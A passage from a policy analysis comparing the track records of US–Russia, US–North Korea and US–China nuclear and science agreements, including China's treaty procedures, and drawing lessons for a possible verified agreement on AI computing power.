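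The inspections in those years took place under an older treaty, START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in 1991. It expired on 5 December 2009, before its replacement was ready. Obama and Medvedev declared that they would continue to work together in the spirit of START I, and the Moscow Treaty remained legally binding on both countries, but neither could inspect the other's missiles until New START entered into force fourteen months later.

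## Two informal agreements of the 1990s with opposite fates

In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of uranium from nuclear weapons, diluted into fuel for power stations. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors that could produce plutonium for bombs. Bill Clinton's administration signed both deals without sending either to the Senate as a treaty. Russia finished its deliveries on schedule in 2013, but the North Korean deal, known as the Agreed Framework, collapsed at the end of 2002.

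The two agreements were informal only in that neither was a ratified treaty. The uranium deal was a binding executive agreement, while the Agreed Framework was a political commitment, like the Iran deal.

| | Uranium purchase agreement | Agreed Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | Russia | North Korea |
| What the partner gave up | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium | Use and construction of its plutonium plants |
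| What it was to receive | Cash for each delivery | Fuel oil every year, and two power reactors later |
| Main source of the money | American electricity companies | Congress for the oil; South Korea and Japan for the reactors |
| Monitors | American officials in Russia, Russian officials in the United States | IAEA inspectors |
| Outcome | Completed in 2013 | Collapsed in 2002 |

### The uranium purchase agreement

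Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the uranium deal in a newspaper article in October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia was about to inherit more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and had little money to guard it. George H. W. Bush's negotiators initialled a draft in August 1992, and the United States and Russia signed it four weeks after Bill Clinton took office.

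The six-page *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1993) took effect on signature, and either side could end it on 12 months' notice. American obligations depended on government funds being available. If the funds ran out, Russia could seek money from any private American company.

The details were in a commercial contract, nearly an inch thick, between the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) and Tenex, a Russian state exporter. The American government owned USEC until 1998, when it sold the company to private shareholders. In a full year, Russia would mix 30 tonnes of weapons uranium, enriched to about 90%, with 885 tonnes of much less enriched material to make 915 tonnes of reactor fuel at about 4.4%. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion over 20 years.

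### How payment on delivery worked

USEC paid for the enrichment work in each shipment, about two thirds of the fuel's value, within 60 days of delivery. It then resold the fuel to electricity companies, usually at a profit. By October 2000 it had paid Tenex about $1.6 billion, according to the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). Almost none of that money needed a vote in Congress.

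Neither side had to trust the other much. At the later rate of about $450 million a year, 60 days of unpaid deliveries came to roughly $75 million, less than 1% of what Russia expected to earn from enrichment over the whole deal. Russia could stop shipping before it lost much more if USEC stopped paying, but it had a reason to keep shipping as long as USEC paid, since it earned nothing otherwise.

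Several organisations also had a reason to keep the arrangement going. Russia's atomic energy ministry received money for reactor safety, environmental clean-up and new plants, and the revenue became part of the federal budget. USEC came to depend on Russia for half of the fuel it sold, and closed one of its two American enrichment plants. By 2004 uranium from Russian warheads met about 45% of American demand for reactor fuel and generated a tenth of the country's electricity, according to *Energy from Bombs* (2004) by James Timbie, a State Department adviser who worked on the deal.

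American trade rules strengthened Russia's interest in the deal. After American uranium producers complained in 1991 that Soviet uranium was selling at unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department imposed a 116% deposit on imports. A settlement with Russia in October 1992 allowed unlimited imports of enrichment work if the uranium came from weapons, but largely kept out new sales of ordinary Russian uranium. Russia could therefore sell much enrichment in the United States only by continuing to destroy weapons material.

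### The third that went unpaid

The most serious trouble concerned the natural uranium in the fuel, which made up the remaining third of its value. An electricity company normally buys natural uranium from a mine and pays an enrichment company to process it. When USEC supplied Russian fuel instead, the customer's natural uranium stayed in USEC's stores. Under the original contract, USEC would pay Russia for an equivalent amount only when it used or sold that uranium. USEC had no use for the uranium, and the trade settlement prevented USEC from selling it in the United States. The unpaid bill could have reached $4 billion by 2013.

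American uranium mining companies had good reason to resist a solution that put the uranium on the market. In Columbia University's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026), Newton, who worked for a uranium trader in 1992, recalls fears that government sales of the Russian material would dramatically reduce prices. In 1996 Congress tried a compromise that gave Russia ownership of the natural uranium and allowed sales in the United States under a quota that would grow each year. But prices fell, a tentative sale to three Western companies collapsed in 1998, and Russia still could not get the money it expected.

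Russia halted deliveries three times over this problem, including for much of 1997 and from late 1998 into early 1999. Congress then appropriated $325 million to buy the natural uranium from two years of deliveries. In a further settlement, the three Western companies received an option to buy later supplies, Russia could take home whatever they didn't buy, and both governments agreed to keep large stocks off the market. The governments' texts are dated 24 March 1999, the day NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The bombing held up START II in the Duma, but uranium shipments still resumed.

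These interruptions are good evidence that prompt payment matters. The two governments and the binding agreement were the same throughout, and deliveries broke down over the part Russia was not being paid for. The interruptions also show the limits of prompt payment, because Russia was willing to hold up shipments USEC was paying for to get a better price for the rest.

### Court claims, falling prices and new presidents

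In late 1999 USEC asked the American government for $200 million, complaining that falling fuel prices had reduced its profits, and considered resigning as the American buyer. Officials interviewed possible replacements. USEC withdrew the request and stayed, saying it would lose more in the long run by giving up control of the Russian supply.

The next interruption came in May 2000, when Russia stopped shipments because it feared that Noga, a Swiss trading company, would seize its uranium or the payments for it. Noga had won a claim against Russia over an unrelated deal and had gone to American courts to collect. On 21 June Clinton declared a national emergency and used his economic powers to protect the assets. Deliveries restarted soon afterwards.

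USEC and Tenex agreed on a new pricing formula in the last days of Clinton's presidency. George W. Bush's administration reviewed it and withheld approval for more than a year, partly to make USEC commit to building a modern enrichment plant. The administration kept the purchase agreement, on which the Senate never voted, and the State Department announced approval of the new formula on 19 June 2002. Six days earlier, Bush had taken the United States out of the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

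The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013) reported that the last cargo left St Petersburg in November 2013. The deal had outlasted the presidencies of Clinton, Bush and Boris Yeltsin. The 500 tonnes of uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, at the Energy Department's estimate of 25 kilograms each.

### Monitors at both ends

American monitors could visit plants in Russia's closed nuclear cities up to six times a year, for up to five days each time. The Energy Department opened a permanent office at the Ural plant in Novouralsk in August 1996, and its staff had daily access to the area where Russian workers diluted the uranium. Monitors sealed containers, copied accounting records and watched Russian technicians take measurements with American equipment. Russia had matching rights, and its officials made seven visits to American plants between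 1996 and 1998 to check that nobody was turning the fuel back into weapons material.

The system had considerable gaps. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring was in place. Washington accepted this to get the uranium out of the country quickly. Monitors also had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart, so they could confirm that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium but could not trace it to a warhead. According to the Energy Department's record of the *HEU Transparency Program*, the agreement was meant to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier arms treaties.

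The United States got some better access by paying for it. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries, and most were in place within about a year. But the most useful one, equipment to continuously measure the uranium flowing through the pipes, reached the first plant two years late and was still not in routine use in 1999. The United States had paid before it received the equipment's data, so it had less to withhold while Russia argued about how the Americans would use the data.

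### The Agreed Framework

The Agreed Framework grew out of a much more dangerous dispute. In 1992 IAEA inspectors concluded that North Korea had probably separated plutonium on three or four occasions, although it had declared only one. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June, hours before it took effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. The United States prepared sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and returned with an offer to freeze the North's nuclear program.

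Under the deal that followed, North Korea stopped operating its small reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, and stopped building two larger reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) reported that the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for about 50 bombs a year. In return, the United States would arrange the supply of two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also reduce trade barriers and open offices in each other's capitals.

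State Department lawyers intended the 1994 Agreed Framework to be a political commitment. They wanted Washington to be free to respond if North Korea misbehaved, without owing it two reactors under international law. They pointed out that, despite the document's title, its preamble used the word "decided" rather than "agreed". The document also had no provisions for entry into force, amendment or disputes. GAO accepted the lawyers' conclusion but thought the wording was less clear than they claimed. *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, by the Congressional Research Service, calls the deal an "executive agreement".

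Some of the promises later became legally binding. In March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea signed an agreement creating the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to provide the oil and reactors. KEDO then signed a binding supply agreement with North Korea. Congress approved neither agreement. The reactors therefore had the strongest legal backing of any part of the bargain, yet KEDO never finished either of them.

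IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen plants, but North Korea did not have to allow a full investigation of its nuclear history until KEDO had completed a significant part of the reactor project. The Congressional Research Service (2001) described this as a delay of at least five years. The inspectors could be fairly sure that the Yongbyon reactor was off, but they had no general right to search for secret work elsewhere.

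### Oil from Congress and reactors that came late

In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use the "full powers" of his office to arrange the oil and reactors. He could not promise the money itself. If other suppliers failed, he would provide the oil or reactors only with the approval of Congress. Eighteen days after the two governments signed the Framework, Republicans won control of both houses in the midterm elections.

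The United States needed about $30 million a year for oil and KEDO's running costs, a small sum in the federal budget. But Congress had to appropriate it repeatedly for a deal that most members had never voted on and many disliked. GAO noted that a non-binding agreement could pressure Congress to fund something it had little involvement in. Congress responded by attaching conditions, including a requirement that the president certify how the project was going. KEDO fell into debt and delivered some of the oil late.

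South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4 billion to $6 billion. Their willingness to pay depended on their relations with North Korea, which were poor. A North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea in 1996, and in August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. Japan then temporarily withheld its support. No one had agreed to pay for modernising North Korea's power grid, which would cost up to $750 million and was needed to deliver the reactors' electricity. By 2002 the first reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

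The United States was slow in other ways too. It lifted few trade restrictions before 2000, and the two countries never opened the offices they had planned. Aoki (2018) challenges the common view that the United States was carrying out its side smoothly until North Korea cheated. North Korea had a legitimate complaint about the delays, though they do not explain all of its behaviour.

### The hidden enrichment programme

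The Framework did survive one suspicion of cheating. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

North Korea was meanwhile acquiring the means to enrich uranium, a route to a bomb that did not need the reactors at Yongbyon. The Framework's freeze did not mention enrichment directly. But the Framework also committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out a 1991 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, so the secret work clearly broke the agreement. According to the encyclopaedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, the State Department's coordinator for the Framework until 2000, said that officials had known about the cheating since 1998.

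Bush at first kept the deal after taking office. In June 2001 he announced that he also wanted to discuss missiles and conventional forces. In March 2002 he declined to certify that North Korea was complying, but waived the requirement so that American support could continue (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment and reported that its officials had admitted to a programme, which North Korea later denied. KEDO decided in November to stop the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants, and the inspectors had left by the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then separated plutonium from the fuel held in storage during the freeze, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

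It is still unclear how far the enrichment programme had advanced by 2002. American intelligence officials said in 2007 that they had become less certain that North Korea had been pursuing production-scale enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, so the suspicion was well founded even if the early estimates were too high. Ending the Framework over the hidden programme did considerable harm, because North Korea restarted its plutonium plants years before anyone outside the country saw a centrifuge running.

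The freeze had lasted eight years, only about a year less than inspections under New START, and North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon during that time. The Framework was not a complete failure, although it ended within the next president's first two years.

### Why one deal lasted

Neither agreement had Senate consent, so that cannot explain why only one lasted. The one that lasted was legally binding, which might explain part of the difference, but differences between the bargains themselves probably mattered more. Russia interrupted deliveries several times despite its legal obligations and resumed them after Washington addressed its concerns about payment or a court case. KEDO's supply agreement was also binding, and it still failed.

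Russia could sell its surplus material without weakening its defence, because it kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium and thousands of warheads. North Korea was giving up what might have been its only route to a nuclear arsenal, and one of its few means of getting American attention. Regular payments might not have persuaded it to do that permanently.

The uranium deal also made progress that neither side could easily reverse. By October 2000 Russia had diluted about 103 tonnes of its uranium, which would have remained unusable in weapons even if the agreement had ended then. North Korea had only shut down its reactor, which it could restart within months, and it still had the fuel rods from 1994.

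The timing of the benefits also differed. Russia received money throughout the 20 years. North Korea's largest reward was years away, and it would have to open its nuclear history to inspectors before it received the most important reactor parts. The United States and North Korea each had reason to doubt that the other would complete that exchange. North Korea did receive regular oil shipments, but these depended on annual votes by legislators who had no commercial or political stake in continuing them.

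Even with payment on delivery, the uranium deal needed political support. When it required $325 million, Congress provided the money in a single appropriation, more than ten times what the Framework cost the United States each year. Members liked buying up Russian bomb material and distrusted North Korea. If Congress had disliked the uranium deal as much as it disliked the Framework, the unpaid third might have ended the deal.

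Shared commercial interests did not guarantee a renewal either. Timbie had hoped that Russia would dilute another 500 tonnes after 2013, but it chose not to. American companies continued to buy ordinary enriched uranium from Russia until Congress passed a ban in 2024, with waivers available until the end of 2027. By August 2026, GAO's *Actions Needed to Enhance Cost Reporting and Economic Analysis* (2026) listed the ban among the factors that could affect American fuel supplies.

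For an agreement on computing power, the most important difference between the two deals is what had to be verified. Under the uranium deal, the United States needed to know that Russia was diluting weapons uranium and shipping the result. Russia could have enriched more uranium at a secret plant without breaking the agreement. North Korea promised, in part, not to do certain things anywhere in the country, and inspectors with access only to declared sites could not confirm that it was complying. A compute agreement could reward some actions as they happened, perhaps by releasing chips in stages, but would also have to deal with undeclared data centres.

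## The US–China nuclear agreement and how China makes treaties

China and the United States have had a binding agreement on civil nuclear energy since 1985. Each country may check how the other uses the nuclear material and equipment it supplies, so this is the nearest thing they have to a precedent for compute verification. The agreement and its 2015 successor have lasted through four Chinese leaders and seven American presidents. But for the first twelve years no American company could export nuclear equipment under it, and the US government has again restricted the trade since 2018.

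### Section 123 and the agreement of 1985

American companies cannot sell a foreign country a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel unless the two governments have a cooperation agreement. The rule is in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so officials call these "123 agreements". Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, class them as congressional-executive agreements and explain how Congress reviews them. The president sends Congress the text with an assessment of the proliferation risk and consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days. Congress then has another 60 days to consider the agreement. If the agreement meets the Act's standards, it can take effect after that unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. If the president has exempted it from any of the standards, it can take effect only if Congress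 enacts a resolution in favour.

An ordinary 123 agreement is much harder to block than an Article II treaty, which 34 senators can defeat. Opponents of a 123 agreement need majorities in both houses to pass a resolution against it, and two thirds of each house if the president vetoes the resolution. But the agreement permits trade and doesn't guarantee it, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license each export of reactor parts or fuel.

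Talks with China began in 1981. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and the Atomic Energy Act required China to get American consent before reprocessing American fuel. Chinese negotiators objected that this infringed their sovereignty. The Americans also wanted IAEA safeguards on whatever they supplied. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, told Ronald Reagan that the Chinese had "adamantly refused", according to the Congressional Research Service's history *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (August 2015).

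Negotiators initialled the agreement during Reagan's visit to China in April 1984, but Reagan did not send it to Congress until July 1985. American officials spent part of that time seeking assurances that China would not help other countries build nuclear weapons, after reports that Chinese technicians were working at a secret Pakistani nuclear plant. The assurances they got were mostly oral. Edward Markey, the agreement's leading critic in the House, said that the American negotiator wrote down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and that Chinese officials declined to sign it but nodded.

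Congress approved the agreement on conditions. The Senate passed a joint resolution by voice vote and the House by 307 to 112, and Reagan signed it on 16 December 1985 as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-183* (1985). It barred all exports under the agreement until the president had reported on China's non-proliferation record, certified three things, and waited 30 days:

- The arrangements for exchanging information and visits would effectively ensure that China used American supplies only for peaceful purposes.
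- China had given more information about its non-proliferation policies and was not breaking the American rule against nuclear trade with countries that help others get the bomb.
- A promise to consider Chinese reprocessing requests favourably did not oblige the United States to grant them.

The resolution also made each export subject to the American laws in force at the time of export. The acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had pointed out to Reagan that an unusual clause in the agreement limited Congress's freedom to pass later laws on the subject. The clause might have given China some protection if Washington changed its mind, but Congress effectively removed that protection with the resolution.

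### Twelve years without exports

The agreement entered into force on 30 December 1985, but Reagan never made the certifications. After Chinese troops killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress passed a sanctions law that suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification. Bill Clinton later told Congress that the United States had held back because of continuing contacts between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's weapons programme.

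By 1997 Beijing was asking the United States to implement the agreement, and American companies were lobbying for access to a market worth perhaps $50 billion. Just before President Jiang Zemin's state visit that October, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised, in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton sent Congress the certifications on 12 January 1998 (Clinton 1998, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). The House had voted 393 to 29 to extend its review from 30 days to 120, but the change did not become law. The review ended on 18 March with no bill to block the agreement.

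The conditions gave Washington leverage, and the promise about Iran was probably the best result. They also delayed cooperation for more than twelve of the agreement's thirty years. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that an American agreement can be binding, in force and approved by both houses of Congress, and still deliver nothing for more than a decade.

In April 2000 the US Energy Department was still holding up 16 applications to transfer nuclear technology. It wanted a general promise that China would not pass the technology to third countries, but China would give only separate assurances for each case. The governments settled the dispute in 2003 by exchanging diplomatic notes that provided for case-by-case review. In 2007 Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors, 22 years after the original agreement.

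### Visits instead of inspections

Officials initialled the terms for checking in June 1987 and signed them in May 1998. The full text is in the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Concerning Reciprocal Arrangements for Exchanges of Information and Visits* (1998). Each country would invite the other's officials to see the items their country had supplied. They could visit reactors once a year, during refuelling if it took place, and all other items at least once every two years. The receiving country would confirm each delivery within 30 days. On request, it would report the amount, form and location of the material it had, and how much heat a reactor had generated. Experts can use the heat figure to estimate how much plutonium the reactor produced.

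The governments avoided the word "inspection". Visitors would "observe and exchange views" and share technical experience, and the preamble referred to sovereignty and non-interference. The visitors had no right to arrive at short notice or to look for undeclared items. The governments would try to resolve any discrepancies in the records through diplomatic channels. The arrangement was fully reciprocal, although almost all exports were expected to go to China.

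The Department of Energy defended these light checks by arguing that China had little reason to cheat. China already had military plants for making bomb material, so it would gain almost nothing by diverting American fuel and would lose American cooperation if caught. That argument was reasonable for reactor fuel in 1998, but it does not apply to AI chips. Commercial laboratories and armies can use the same chips, and China has no separate military surplus of chips that would make diversion pointless.

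Even for nuclear trade, the argument has weakened. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service judged that China was unlikely to enlarge its arsenal significantly in the near future. It cited an estimate of about 250 warheads, but by 2024 the Pentagon estimated more than 600. If negotiators design checks around a partner's current incentives, those checks may be too weak a decade later.

### The 2015 successor

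The second agreement is considerably stricter. The Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015), the official text, applies IAEA safeguards to American nuclear material in China and Chinese material in the United States. China had refused this thirty years earlier. It had since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and brought into force a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1989 and an Additional Protocol in 2002. But as a recognised nuclear power, it still chooses which of its plants to open to the agency.

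If those safeguards are not being carried out, the agreement allows each country to review the design of the relevant plants, require records, send inspectors, install devices and take its own measurements. The host can object to particular inspectors but cannot unreasonably refuse them. On paper, China has therefore accepted direct American inspection with equipment, which is much closer to compute verification than an annual visit is.

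Either government can end the agreement on a year's notice, and can suspend cooperation if the other does not comply. The duties on peaceful use, storage and safeguards continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the supplied items remain usable.

Barack Obama sent this agreement to Congress on 21 April 2015, three months before the Iran deal. Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, who were also fighting that deal, introduced a Senate resolution against the agreement, and Joe Wilson introduced a House resolution to approve it. Neither chamber acted before the review ended on 31 July. The agreement took effect on 29 October, and Kerr and Nikitin listed it as still in force in September 2026. It expires in October 2045 and has no provision for renewal, so the governments would have to negotiate a new agreement and Congress would have to review it.

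The United States has nevertheless stopped much of the cooperation by restricting exports, which it could do without withdrawing from the agreement. TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, agreed in 2015 to build its first reactor in China but lost the project three years later, when Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports (Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The Energy Department said it wanted to prevent China from illegally diverting the technology to military uses. In June 2025, during a trade dispute, the Commerce Department suspended licences for parts used in Chinese nuclear power plants (Marine Link, *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China*, 2025).

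The checks also cannot settle the accusation of diversion, because visitors can confirm where a pump or a fuel rod is but not whether engineers have taken its design to a submarine yard.

China has accepted foreign checks slowly, and mainly on things it had bought and wanted to keep buying. Australia, which has had a similar agreement with China since 2007, reported that all its material was satisfactorily accounted for in 2013. An agreement on computing power would have to cover chips that China designed and made itself, and perhaps some held by the military. China has never given the United States that kind of access to its own nuclear industry.

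### The science and technology agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was an executive agreement. Government agencies on both sides used it as the basis for more detailed arrangements on subjects such as health, agriculture and earthquakes. The two governments renewed it roughly every five years, including after the Tiananmen crackdown and during Donald Trump's first term.

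The US–China science and technology agreement nearly ended under Joe Biden. Critics in Congress argued that China was gaining military benefits from joint research, while American officials complained about access to data and the safety of researchers in China. The governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024 while they continued to negotiate. On 13 December, five weeks before Biden left office, they signed a protocol extending it for five years from the date it had lapsed, until August 2029.

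Renewal required a narrower agreement. It now covers only basic research between government bodies, with new rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, so AI is excluded. The 1979 agreement is probably the most durable general arrangement between the two governments, but it has required little of either one. It has no inspections, and each agency can decide project by project whether to cooperate.

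### Who approves treaties in China

China's rules for making treaties are in the Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, which its legislature adopted on 28 December 1990. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes the treaties. The most important ones then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. If the committee approves a treaty, the president signs the ratification.

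| Kind of agreement | Approval after signing | Who decides on withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political treaties; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; anything that conflicts with Chinese law; anything the parties agree to ratify; other treaties that need ratification | Standing Committee | Standing Committee |
| Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council | State Council |
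| Minor agreements, including those between ministries | None, but officials file them with the State Council or the foreign ministry | The body that made the agreement |

The last column follows from Article 19, under which China leaves an agreement by the same procedure it used to join. This is the mirror principle that Harold Koh proposed for the United States, and Russia's law is similar. But China's law, unlike Russia's, does not mention suspension, so no legislator has a clear right to approve or reverse a suspension.

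Arms control is not on the list of treaties that the Standing Committee must ratify. The 2015 nuclear agreement was between the two governments and took effect through an exchange of diplomatic notes. The 1990 law provides this method for agreements that the State Council approves, so the nuclear agreement may never have gone to the legislature. An agreement on computing power probably would, because letting foreigners examine data centres would be hard to reconcile with Chinese laws on state secrets and data security. The United States could also remove any doubt by asking for a clause that required ratification.

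The State Council added more detailed rules that took effect on 1 January 2023. According to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022), the rules have 36 articles, many of which set deadlines for negotiating, signing and filing treaties. The rules list ten types of treaty for ratification, but they do not change the basic division of powers in the 1990 law.

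### Where the Party decides

Under China's new rules, officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The full committee usually meets only once a year, so in practice the reports go to the small group of leaders around Xi Jinping. The requirement would apply to an agreement that opened Chinese data centres to Americans.

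The Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, places all of China's foreign relations under the Party's leadership and makes the Party's central foreign affairs body, which Xi heads, responsible for decisions and coordination. The law confirms the Standing Committee's power to ratify and end treaties, and it commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith. But it also forbids officials to carry them out in a way that harms sovereignty, national security or the public interest. A ministry that wanted to keep inspectors out could easily cite that provision. Citing it would not excuse a breach under the Vienna Convention, but the inspectors would still be denied access.

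A foreign government should therefore look for two decisions. The Party leadership decides first, and its decision determines whether anyone will obey the agreement. The Standing Committee or State Council then makes the formal decision that binds China under its own law.

### What a Chinese ratification tells other governments

Ratification is informative when a government could fail to get it. When 13 Republican senators voted for New START, Russia learned what it could not from Obama's signature alone, that some of his rivals also supported the treaty and might defend it after he left office.

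The Standing Committee appears never to have rejected a treaty that the leadership wanted. According to an article on the 1990 law from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, China's eight minor parties officially take part in government rather than oppose it, and it would be unrealistic to expect the legislature to act like South Korea's. Chinese legislators can still show disagreement. In 1992 nearly a third of the delegates to the full Congress voted against the Three Gorges Dam or abstained, but the government built it anyway. Washington would mainly learn from a unanimous vote for an AI agreement that Xi supported it, which it would already know from his signature.

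Chinese leaders do attach weight to ratification, however. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the same day as the United States, and still has not ratified it thirty years later. Withholding a Standing Committee vote for so long would make little sense if the vote committed China to nothing. The leadership may be keeping ratification as a bargaining chip, since the US Senate has rejected the treaty, or it may want the freedom to test again. Either explanation implies that China would give something up by ratifying.

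Ratification would also give the Standing Committee an opportunity to change the secrecy and data laws so that Chinese officials have legal authority to admit inspectors. Without those changes, a data centre manager might reasonably fear prosecution for answering a foreign inspector's questions.

### The record for and against

China has kept some specific commitments for a long time, even when they were informal. China made its 1997 promise about Iran in a confidential letter, with no provision for inspections. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no sign that the Chinese government or Chinese companies had engaged in nuclear cooperation with Iran. Hu Jintao replaced Jiang during that period. The promise was easy to keep in one respect, because Iran was a much smaller customer than the United States.

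China also announced in 1996 that it would stop nuclear testing, and for years there was little reason to doubt it. In February 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret test in 2020, and China denied it. An on-site inspection might settle the dispute, but the test ban treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which hasn't happened.

China has interpreted broader commitments more loosely. When it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries with non-binding rules, the other members let it finish reactors it had already started in Pakistan. It then agreed to build more there, which American officials called inconsistent with its commitments. Chinese companies kept selling missile parts and other sensitive goods to Iran and North Korea. A senior State Department official told senators in 2015 that China lacked both the political commitment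 and the enforcement staff to stop them. For compute verification, this risk is separate from withdrawal, because the government might intend to comply but fail to control its companies.

China has also let some voluntary transparency lapse. For about twenty years it reported its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA annually, as eight other countries do. Its last report covered the end of 2016. China stopped sending the figures shortly before its nuclear arsenal began to grow quickly, but it did not formally withdraw from the reporting guidelines.

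A binding treaty did not prevent a dispute over Hong Kong. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong's system and freedoms would remain unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020 and rewrote Hong Kong's election rules the next year, Britain declared China in continuing breach of the declaration. China denies this and regards Hong Kong as an internal matter, so the case may be better evidence of how it treats commitments on sovereignty than of how it treats treaties in general.

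Taiwan presents the most serious risk to an agreement with the United States. On 5 August 2022, two days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi left the island, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change, illegal drugs and criminal cases. Some of this cooperation rested on binding agreements, including one on judicial assistance signed in 2000. Agreements of that kind require the Standing Committee's approval, but the ministry announced the suspension without any public vote. Another agreement, from 1998, set up regular meetings on safety at sea, and naval officers did not meet under it again until April 2024.

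Three months later China stopped its new consultations with Washington on nuclear arms control, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023.

Like Russia's suspension of New START over Ukraine, these breaks had nothing to do with the subject of the talks. Breaks this long could also seriously damage an inspection system. If a country's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a 20-month gap, like the one in the maritime meetings, would leave inspectors with no records for about two thirds of the chips. China did resume most of the suspended contacts after Xi and Biden met, so the suspensions were less final than many American withdrawals. But after a gap in inspections, inspectors would also have to reconstruct the inventory, which is much harder than resuming talks.

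### After Xi

Xi has led the Party since November 2012. China removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and he began a third term as Party leader in 2022. He is 73 and has not publicly chosen a successor. If China signs an agreement in the next year or two, Xi might stay in power for a long time afterward, or there might be an unplanned change of leader.

Earlier successions in China give some reason to hope that an agreement would last. Jiang, Hu and Xi each kept the 1985 nuclear agreement, and the opening to the United States survived Mao Zedong's death in 1976, although Deng reversed much of Mao's domestic policy. But Jiang and Hu shared power with other senior leaders who had helped make the policies they inherited. Xi has concentrated decisions in his own hands, so an AI agreement might depend more on one person's judgment.

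His successor could easily leave the agreement. The Standing Committee would approve a withdrawal as readily as it had approved the agreement, and the foreign ministry could suspend inspections without asking the committee. A new leader would also need support from the army and the security services, the institutions most likely to resent foreign inspectors. But a leader in a weak position might want to avoid a confrontation with Washington. Nobody outside the leadership, and probably few people inside it, could estimate the likelihood of withdrawal with much confidence.

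### The agencies that would carry an AI agreement

The nuclear agreement names two Chinese bodies to carry it out, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Energy Administration. China has no obvious equivalent for AI. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 paper from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis written before the new AI dialogue began, found that neither country had an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced AI and the authority to act on it. In China, the relevant powers are spread across several agencies.

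| Chinese body | Present role | What it might have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards and computing infrastructure | Run a registry of chips |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including data centres | Declare the sites |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | Match declared models to training runs |
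| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, policing and network security | Clear inspectors and protect secrets |
| People's Liberation Army | Follows AI through its own separate channels | Declare or exempt military computing |
| Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Commerce | Diplomacy, trade talks and export controls | Negotiate, and answer American questions |

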